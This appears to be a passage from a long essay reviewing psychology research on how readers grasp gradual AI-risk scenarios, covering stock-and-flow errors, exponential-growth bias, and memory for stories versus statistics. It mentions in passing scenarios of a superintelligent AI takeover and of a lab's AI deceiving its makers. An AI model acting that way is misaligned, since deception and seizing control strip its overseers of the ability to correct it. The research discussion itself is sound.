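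The difficulty Abbott describes is greatest when the participants all differ. If they are alike, a writer can describe one and multiply, as Scott Alexander did with his thousand fish farmers. Most readers can follow the multiplication, even though it isn't a story.

### Pacemakers and lead birds

Research on science teaching also suggests that people look for something directing a change. Chi (2005), in *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes*, contrasted direct processes, such as the heart pushing blood through the body, with emergent ones, such as dye spreading in water without anything pushing it towards the clear parts.

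Suppose the left half of a glass contains 100 molecules of dye and the right half contains 20. Each molecule has a one-in-ten chance of crossing to the other half each second. In the first second, about 10 molecules move right and 2 move left, so the right half gains about 8. Once each half has 60, about 6 cross in each direction every second, and the colour stays even although the molecules are moving as much as before. A student who thinks the dye is heading for clear water would probably expect the molecules to stop once they had spread out.

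Chi argues that such misconceptions survive ordinary lessons because students assume every process is direct and don't know there is another kind. She therefore suggests teaching the general structure of emergent processes so that students can recognise it in electricity, heat and evolution. A later chapter from the same line of research, *Addressing robust misconceptions through the ontological distinction between sequential and emergent processes*, traces the assumption to a "narrative-like" way of thinking that people learn from stories and everyday routines. This fits Abbott's argument, but it is a proposed explanation of students' errors that nobody has observed directly.

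The education researchers Uri Wilensky and Mitchel Resnick studied what Resnick called the "centralized mindset", the assumption that a pattern must have a leader, such as a bird at the front of the flock. Their paper *Thinking in Levels* attributes many misunderstandings to confusion between the parts of a system and the pattern they form. In a traffic jam, for example, cars drive away at the front while others join at the back, so the jam can move backwards although every car is moving forwards. Likewise, each garden-tool firm makes its own purchasing cheaper, while the industry as a whole becomes less able to cope with a steel shortage.

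Resnick developed StarLogo, a programming language in which students write rules for thousands of simulated creatures and see what patterns result. He described three projects by high-school students and concluded that building such models could help people think beyond the centralized mindset. He observed a few students at work, so his evidence doesn't show how much they would have learned from ordinary lessons.

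NetLogo, a related language, has produced more measurable results. After a week of learning to program models in it, students in two high-school classes were better at applying the principles of complex systems to unfamiliar cases. This is encouraging because readers of a scenario about the future have to do much the same, though few of them will spend a week programming first.

### A falling inflow and a rising total

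Even readers who don't imagine a leader can misunderstand a process by misreading its figures. Many figures on a trend dashboard are flows, which measure how much enters or leaves in a given period. A stock is the amount that has built up, like the water in a bathtub, and it rises whenever more flows in than out, even if the inflow is falling.

Suppose that 20 government offices depend on software that none of their staff can check. Every year more offices become dependent on it, and 5 retrain their staff and recover:

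| Year | Offices that become dependent | Offices that recover | Dependent offices at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5 | 55 |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 80 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 95 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 98 |

In year 4, the number of dependent offices is at its highest yet, five times its starting level. A minister could still truthfully announce that the number of offices becoming dependent each year had fallen by three quarters since year 1. The total begins to fall only in year 6, when more offices recover than become dependent.

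*Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) tested whether people can work this out. The researchers gave 173 graduate students, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for half an hour. At least 95 per cent could say when the most people entered and when the most left. Only 44 per cent could say when the store was fullest, although they only had to find where the two lines crossed, and 31 per cent could say when it was emptiest.

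The most common mistake was choosing the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the expectation that a stock will follow the same pattern as its flow. Someone who applied it to the government offices would say that dependence peaked in year 1.

Cronin and colleagues then tried to make the task easier:

| Participants | What changed | Knew when the stock was highest | Knew when it was lowest |
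|---|---|---|---|
| 264 MIT graduate students | Only 12 minutes of data, as a line graph, bar graph, table or text | 56% | 46% |
| 47 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates | Some saw a bathtub or two moving cars instead of a store | 28% | 26% |
| 32 George Mason undergraduates, first attempt | They could leave early once every answer was right | 16% | 13% |
| 37 George Mason undergraduates | They first did a simple counting exercise | 27% | 38% |

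These groups are not directly comparable, because the MIT students had far more mathematical training than most people. Within each group the changes made little difference, except for the counting exercise. Similar students who hadn't done it scored only 8 and 16 per cent, but almost half of the students who did it got the exercise wrong. It described an empty store that 10 people entered and 5 left every minute. Most of those who made a mistake wrote that the store held 5 people each minute, when the correct answers were 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25.

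The undergraduates who could leave early learned only whether their answers were right or wrong. On average they needed 4.6 attempts to get both answers about the stock right, and some had still not managed it after an hour.

For scenario writers, the comparison of formats matters most. The text version listed the arrivals and departures in sentences, minute by minute, and 47 per cent of the students who read it could tell when the store was fullest. The figure was 52 per cent with a line graph, 54 with a table and 69 with a bar graph. These differences were too small to rule out chance, but sentences clearly didn't make the task easy. The text was hardly a story, though. It gave no reason for anyone to enter or leave, so a good explanation could still help readers.

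In the last experiment, 282 MIT graduate students each saw one of eight graphs of arrivals at and departures from a store, and drew the number of people in the store over time. Overall, 54 per cent drew the right shape. One group saw arrivals fall steadily but stay above departures until the end, as they do in the first five years of the government example. In this group 44 per cent made a mistake, but only a third of those drew the store emptying, and almost half drew a straight rising line, missing only that the rise was slowing. So about six out of seven students in this group did not confuse a slower rise with a fall.

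Another group saw arrivals rise to a peak and then fall. The right answer was an S-shaped curve, like AI's share of output in the two-sector calculation, and 53 per cent drew it. Most of the others drew a hump. A reader who made that mistake with yearly gains in AI's share would think the share itself had started to fall soon after the halfway point.

A writer can prevent much of this confusion by giving the stock next to the flow, as in "ten more offices became dependent this year, bringing the total to 100". Writers need to take the same care with official statistics, because unemployment can rise while layoffs fall if hiring falls even more.

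### Underestimating growth

People also tend to underestimate quantities that keep multiplying. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) gave students at Penn State a pollution index for 1970 to 1974, with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, and at that rate the index would pass 22,000 in 1979.

The students' predictions were far too low. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that a simple formula described their answers well. The students multiplied by the same number each year, but that number was too small. If the true growth factor is eᵇ, they used roughly e^(βb), with β usually below 0.2. For the pollution index, b is 1, so someone with a β of 0.2 would multiply by 1.22 each year and predict about 400 for 1979. As the paper's title implies, a longer series doesn't solve the problem, so adding past years to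 a dashboard may not help readers see where the trend is going.

*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) criticised the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists nevertheless cited more and more during the COVID-19 pandemic. A low prediction in the task might also show common sense rather than bias, because a student could see that the index was multiplying and reasonably doubt that pollution could grow 150-fold in five years.

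Savings are a fairer test, because the bank states the interest rate and the growth keeps compounding. At 7 per cent a year, $100 becomes about $761 in 30 years, but someone who ignores interest on interest would expect only $310. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) classified about a third of a representative sample of Americans as ignoring compounding completely. People who underestimated compounding more had saved less, although other differences between people might explain this.

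For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues (2020) asked people in the United States in March 2020 to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. On average, their estimates rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7 per cent. Uncertainty about the future can't explain the error, because the five days had already passed.

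*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures* summarises two further experiments by Lammers and colleagues, in which participants worked out the growth one step at a time. They made smaller errors than a control group and were more willing to support social distancing. A scenario writer could offer similar help by giving the figures for the years between the first and the last.

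The wording matters too. *Intuition and exponential growth* compared people who learned how fast an imaginary disease grew each day with people who learned how long cases took to double. The disease starts with 974 cases and spreads for 30 days. Between 102 and 116 people answered each question:

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer with a daily growth rate | Median answer with a doubling time |
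|---|---|---|---|
| How many cases at 9% a day (doubling every 8 days)? | About 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| How many cases at 26% a day (doubling every 3 days)? | About 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| How many cases would slowing from the faster rate to the slower one prevent? | About 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

When growth was given as a daily rate, 90 per cent of people underestimated the faster epidemic, compared with 67 per cent when it was given as a doubling time. A writer who wants readers to grasp the two-sector calculation should therefore probably say that AI-run output doubles relative to human-run output every two and a quarter years, not that the ratio grows by 36 per cent a year.

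The question about slowing the disease was the hardest, and 87 per cent of people gave too low an answer even when growth was expressed as doubling times. Readers may therefore underestimate how much a rule can achieve by only slowing a process. Few would guess that cutting growth from 50 to 5 per cent a year delays the Production Web by more than 60 years.

Describing growth in terms of something that shrinks can also help. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made considerably smaller errors with decreasing numbers than with increasing ones. Even so, only about 25 per cent of people who saw numbers gave answers that met the statistical standard. An author could write that the same AI work costs half as much every year, instead of writing that a dollar buys twice as much of it.

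These results apply only while something is growing exponentially. In the two-sector calculation, AI's share reaches 11 per cent in year 8 and half in year 15, whereas a reader who continued in a straight line from year 8 would expect it to reach half in about year 39. But a reader who had learned to expect constant multiplication would overestimate its growth after year 15, because a share of 50 per cent can't multiply by four and a half again.

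### Linear and logarithmic charts

During the pandemic, newspapers and governments published charts of cases on linear and logarithmic scales. Each step up a linear axis adds the same amount, while each step up a logarithmic axis multiplies by the same amount, so the marks might read 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Exponential growth appears as a rising curve on a linear scale and a straight line on a logarithmic one.

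AI-run output in the two-sector calculation grows more than 24,000-fold in 30 years. On a linear chart of the full period, the first 15 years look flat, and a reader might think nothing happened in them. On a logarithmic chart, the growth is visible from the start but looks steady and undramatic.

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to continue the trend in a scatterplot, either by pointing to where the next values would be or by giving a number. The researchers varied the scale of the chart and how far the points were scattered around the trend. People continued linear trends accurately and with hardly any bias, but they consistently underestimated exponential growth when the points were scattered, whichever way they answered. Most statistics about AI are scattered like this because models differ and measurements contain errors.

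Earlier studies disagreed about whether linear or logarithmic scales mislead people more. *Is my visualization better than yours?* suggests that this depends on the reader's task. People made more errors when describing a chart with a logarithmic scale, presumably because a straight line looks like constant growth. The linear scale misled them when they had to predict, since a straight line is easier to extend than a curve that keeps getting steeper.

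A short lesson reduced both problems. Before the lesson, people who had studied the humanities did about as well as people who had studied formal sciences such as mathematics, but those with more mathematical education learned more from it. A general audience may therefore gain less from a note explaining the scale than the specialists who tend to write such notes would. Levy and Tasoff also tried a simple graphical aid for savings, but it did not remove the bias.

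If a writer has room for only one chart, the best scale depends on the question. A logarithmic scale is better for judging when AI-run output might overtake the rest of the economy, as long as the caption gives that output's doubling time. A linear scale is better for showing how much larger one year's increase is than an earlier year's.

### From epidemics to AI scenarios

None of these experiments used a scenario about AI. The participants were pupils in science classes, university students, savers and people living through an epidemic. Most of them had to work out or draw something that a scenario would state. The Citrini memo, for example, gives readers the unemployment rate.

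Readers are more likely to make these errors when they reason beyond the text. They might wonder, for example, how much time is left to introduce a new rule, or whether a slower rise means that the danger has passed. They are also more likely to have existing beliefs about AI than about visitors to a department store. Somebody who distrusts AI companies may assume that they planned everything, even in a scenario where competition drives events.

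Wording may add to the confusion. In the stock-market experiment, agent metaphors made students expect a trend to continue. In a scenario about AI, such a metaphor could offset a reader's tendency to underestimate growth, but it could also suggest that somebody is directing that growth. Because the experiments were separate, they can't show which effect would be stronger.

The garden-tool example could test this more directly. One group would read the plot about Janet Pryce, another the sector version, and a third the sector version with the reason for each step. All three groups would then say whether anyone planned the change, what would have happened if Dunmore had refused the agents, and whether the industry could still be losing trained buyers in a year when fewer firms adopted agents. Readers of the plot might do worse on the question about Dunmore, because the story follows one firm.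 If readers of the sector version without the reasons also thought somebody had planned the change, that would support Abbott's view that people supply a director even when the writer leaves one out.

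## Do readers take in and remember the danger?

A reader can understand how a danger builds up without taking it seriously, or take it seriously and forget it within days. Both seem more likely when the danger has no dramatic moment for a writer to describe.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a decline so severe that humanity could never recover its potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, it happens abruptly, for example when a superintelligent system takes over. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this part of his definition, writing that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

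Suppose ten nurses at a hospital know how to work without its AI system. One retires each year, and nobody trains a replacement. In the first year, a software failure would delay treatment by an hour. After ten years, all ten have gone, and the same failure closes the emergency department. Newspapers report the failure but never reported the retirements that made it so serious.

In Kasirzadeh's own scenario, set in 2040, fabricated news has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Kasirzadeh notes that researchers usually call such problems social or ethical risks and separate them from existential ones, because they consider the effects limited and think society can recover. A reader who does the same could worry about every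 problem in the scenario without seeing a threat to civilisation. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path zigzags because society partly recovers from some of the disruptions, and a reader could mistake each recovery for the end of the danger.

Environmental writers have struggled with this problem for longer. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon used the term "slow violence" for harm that happens gradually, out of sight and across many places, so that people seldom think of it as violence. His examples include drifting poisons, acidifying oceans and the radioactive remains of wars. He begins with a 1991 World Bank memo in favour of moving polluting industries to poor countries, signed by the bank's chief economist, Lawrence Summers, who later said it was ironic. Nixon contrasts the memo with a hypothetical proposal to invade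 Africa with weapons of mass destruction, which anyone would have recognised as violent.

Nixon thinks that both strategic planners and human memory give too little weight to slow deaths. A related chapter of his, *Slow violence, gender, and the environmentalism of the poor* (2011), calls for symbols that represent shapeless disasters and narrative forms that make them urgent. That advice has a drawback for stories about futures without a climax. If the writer of the hospital story adds a frightening scene in the emergency department, readers may remember the software failure and forget the nurses.

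Gradual disempowerment may be even harder to show than slow violence. A poisoned river eventually makes people ill, and doctors can count the patients, but people whose votes matter a little less every decade could stay healthy and well fed.

### One day later

Nixon's remark about memory is a critic's judgement, but economists have tested a similar claim. For *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2022), Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann recruited 1,500 people online and based their main results on the 985 who completed both parts and met the study's conditions.

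Each participant considered three imaginary products, such as a restaurant. Every product had a number of reviews, each either positive or negative, and the participants had to guess how likely a randomly chosen review was to be positive. All mixtures of good and bad reviews were equally likely at the start, so the sensible first guess was 50 per cent. The participants then received a different kind of information about each product:

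- For one product they saw a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive.
- For another they saw a story, which was a single randomly chosen review with six or seven sentences about the reviewer's experience. In one of these, a man called Justin gets stale fish and a rude waiter, and decides never to go back.
- For the remaining product they saw nothing more.

They guessed immediately and again a day later, without seeing the information a second time. More accurate guesses gave them a better chance of winning $30. The first two rows of the table show how far the average guess moved from 50 per cent in the direction the information pointed.

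| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Movement at once | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Movement a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Participants who remembered what kind of information they had seen and whether it was positive | 27% | 61% |

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), statistics had a larger effect than stories at first, but a smaller one the next day. By then the effect of statistics had faded by 73 per cent and that of stories by 32 per cent.

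The first guesses were quite reasonable. A perfect calculation from the ratings alone would have moved them by an average of 22.0 points for the statistics and 18.7 for the stories. The participants learned nothing new overnight, so the later gap must come from memory. Only 7 per cent could repeat the exact statistic, while 45 per cent mentioned details of the story without being specifically asked for them.

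Graeber and colleagues attribute the gap to similarity and interference. People retrieve a memory when something similar reminds them of it, but other memories that resemble the reminder get in the way. People can easily confuse "4 of 13" for a restaurant with "9 of 14" for something else, but they are less likely to confuse Justin's fish with another memory.

Further experiments supported this explanation. The gap between stories and statistics grew when participants had to keep track of three products instead of one, and grew again with six. The effects of stories faded faster when the stories resembled one another. When participants who saw a statistic also imagined a typical review, their first guesses didn't change, but the statistic had more influence on their guesses the next day.

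Emotion seems to matter less. Participants correctly recalled 61 per cent of the stories whose details all matched the rating and 49 per cent of those with neutral details, still far above the 27 per cent for statistics. The difficulty is mostly in recalling the statistic, since among people who remembered what they had seen, a statistic's effect lasted about as well as a story's.

A trend dashboard with a dozen percentages is close to the worst case for memory because the figures all look alike. A reader of the Citrini memo will probably forget that new unemployment claims reached 487,000, but may remember the product manager who ends up driving for Uber. A writer could make a figure distinctive by adding a concrete image. For example, if each of the 45 suppliers left in the garden-tool industry sent a representative, they would all fit on one coach.

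Interference can also make readers confuse similar plots. Someone who has read five scenarios in which a lab's AI deceives its makers may forget which one included a vote.

In a column republished by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, Graeber and colleagues suggest that statistics work best when people act soon after reading them, and stories when people act later. A table could therefore be reasonable for legislators who vote this afternoon, but readers have to remember a scenario about 2035 for much longer.

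### A case is not a plot

The "story" in these experiments is a description of one case. Justin eats a bad meal, but he faces no rival and makes no choice that decides anyone's future. The experiments therefore didn't compare an agent-centred plot with an account of eras or institutions. A later paper by the same research group distinguishes stories, which are data about particular events, from narratives, which organise how people interpret data.

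By that definition, the Citrini memo contains several stories, although most of it is statistics, and a plot consisting only of committee meetings might contain few that anyone would remember. A writer can get the advantage that Graeber and colleagues found without a protagonist, by describing one closed supplier or one ministry that can't check its own software. But the case has to be typical, because if the only ministry in the scenario is unusually incompetent, readers will easily remember its failure and get the wrong idea about other ministries.

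The experiment also measured beliefs about restaurants, and nobody in it felt threatened. It measured those beliefs after one day, while an AI scenario might have to influence what readers think for years.

### When the story turns out to be wrong

A lasting memory of false information is a disadvantage. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, asked 1,500 people to evaluate imaginary companies. Participants saw one analyst's verdict on a company, good or bad, either alone or with a short story supporting it. They knew there was an even chance that the verdict concerned a different company. After making a first guess, they found out whether it did.

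If the verdict was about another company, it was irrelevant to this one, and participants should have gone back to 50 per cent. Their guesses stayed about 1 point away from that after a bare verdict and 4.2 points away after a verdict with a story. Stories had this effect even when participants knew from the start that the information was irrelevant, though a neutral story had no more lasting effect than a bare verdict. People were also more confident in the beliefs that the false stories had left them with.

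This bears on disclaimers such as the Citrini memo's preface and the notes on dates that the *AI 2027* team later added. They probably help, but they may not remove everything a vivid scene has suggested. The comparison is limited, though, because four points out of a hundred is a small effect and because a scenario, unlike a verdict on another company, is relevant, since a reader can reasonably learn from it that something is possible.

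Musolff and colleagues' result also complicates the choice between the two kinds of account. Readers may forget a dry description of eras and percentages more easily, but they may also find it easier to correct their beliefs if they learn that it was wrong.

### One victim or many

Charities have long assumed that one named victim moves people more than a large number does. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested this by paying people $5 for a survey and then inviting them to donate some of the money. In one experiment, people who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read figures about hunger affecting millions gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. People who were taught about this inconsistency gave less to the single victim and no more to the many.

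If that is right, a writer who puts Janet Pryce's dismissed staff next to the industry's employment figures could weaken readers' sympathy for both. But the finding has not held up well. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated two of the experiments in 2023 with hypothetical donations. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, a page in a database of repeated studies, lists the attempt as a failed replication. The kind of victim explained essentially none of the variation in donations, and at most about 0.3 per cent allowing for the margin of error.

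A related claim is that people help a single victim more when they know who the victim is. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) tested this with 2,003 Americans in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, they found no evidence that people were more willing to contribute when the victim was identified.

Maier, Wong and Feldman's result means that a scenario writer shouldn't count on a named victim to make readers care. It doesn't prove that the original result was a fluke, because people may treat imaginary money differently from their own. The results on memory are separate, since they concern what people can recall, not how much they give.

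Researchers have also pooled experiments that compare statistics with individual cases. In a 2015 meta-analysis of health messages, Simone Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more influence on people's beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had more influence on what they intended to do. In 2020, Traci Freling and colleagues found that anecdotes persuaded more when people were emotionally involved, such as when the threat was severe or concerned their own health, and statistics persuaded more when people were less involved.

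These findings fit with the first round of guesses about the restaurants, in which statistics had slightly more effect. They also suggest that the best form could change during a gradual scenario. Few readers feel strongly about how firms buy steel, so figures may be better at convincing them that the practice is spreading. By the time the shortage threatens people's jobs or safety, an individual case may be more persuasive. This inference is tentative, because readers of an AI scenario, unlike patients deciding about a vaccine, usually don't know what to do next.

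### When detail is too convincing

Details that make a scenario memorable can also make it seem more probable than it is. Consider two forecasts:

- In 2035, a government loses control of the software that runs its tax office.
- In 2035, a government dismisses the last staff who can check its tax software and then loses control of it.

The second can't be more probable than the first, because whenever the second comes true, the first does too. If the first has a 10 per cent chance, and four in ten such failures would happen after dismissals, the second has a 4 per cent chance. The second may still sound more likely because it includes a reason.

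Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who named this mistake the conjunction fallacy, found it among professional forecasters too. In 1982, they asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The typical estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events.

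The effect grows with the length of the story. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole sequence has about an 11 per cent chance. A reader who finds every step believable could easily think the ending is likely.

Leaving out a protagonist doesn't prevent this. The Citrini memo's headlines give exact percentages for named companies, and the chance that they all come true is practically zero. An account divided into eras can be more likely to come true if its boundaries are broad. For example, "Robots do most physical work by 2040" could come true in many ways.

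A single detailed story can also make readers underestimate the danger, because those who don't believe in the route it describes may conclude that the danger itself is unlikely. If a catastrophe could happen in five independent ways, each with a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 41 per cent. Real routes would seldom be independent, because the same competition might drive several of them, and the total would then be lower. Telling several versions, as Andrew Critch did with the Production Web, at least shows readers that the outcome doesn't depend on one chain of events.

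A scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried about how good storytelling affects priorities. The scholar said that the books of Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, two well-known writers on superintelligence, contain "wonderful stories" that make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't show superintelligence is the greatest risk.

### Experiments with messages about AI

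Some recent experiments have used messages about AI itself. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions. They gave American readers seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions on topics such as loss of human control, replacement of workers and responsibility for harm.

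The wording made little or no difference to the opinions of the 718 people who read these versions. Agent metaphors did affect students' predictions about share prices. Together, the results suggest that such language may influence expectations about a trend on a chart more than views about a whole technology. Hou and colleagues don't rule out an effect from years of exposure.

Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic risks, including a comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. Their opinions changed substantially, and they began to describe AI in more human terms. So a single reading session can change people's views of AI if the content is alarming enough. But they answered the second set of questions right after reading, and the statistics about restaurants also had their full effect at that stage.

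An alarming message may change opinions without making people want to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw repeated sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

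Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers that nobody has experienced, but their poll didn't test these explanations. It also measured only which messages people preferred, so the messages on existential risk could still have persuaded some of them. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation. This gives them a reason to look for messages that mobilise people, but no obvious reason to favour one theme.

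The result seems encouraging for gradual scenarios, most of which begin with jobs. But personal messages didn't always work. One of the least popular was a very short story about someone whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real. And in focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the risk to politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A structural explanation is supposed to correct this view of the harm as a private problem.

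In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) examined whether dramatic warnings drive out concern about such everyday harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, except for a control group that read none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the evidence for an effect was weak after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

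These headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People in every group thought those harms more likely than existential ones. Warning of a sudden takeover therefore probably doesn't make readers care less about the slower changes.

None of these three studies compared a gradual catastrophe with a sudden one. Hoes and Gilardi's categories would split Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario in two, with the lost jobs and false news under immediate risks and the final collapse under existential ones. In a statistical analysis, their participants' ratings of the two kinds of risk also formed separate groups. People may still see a connection between them, but somebody can evidently be very worried about losing work to AI and hardly worried about a catastrophe, so the writer of a gradual scenario has to explain how the first could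 lead to the second.
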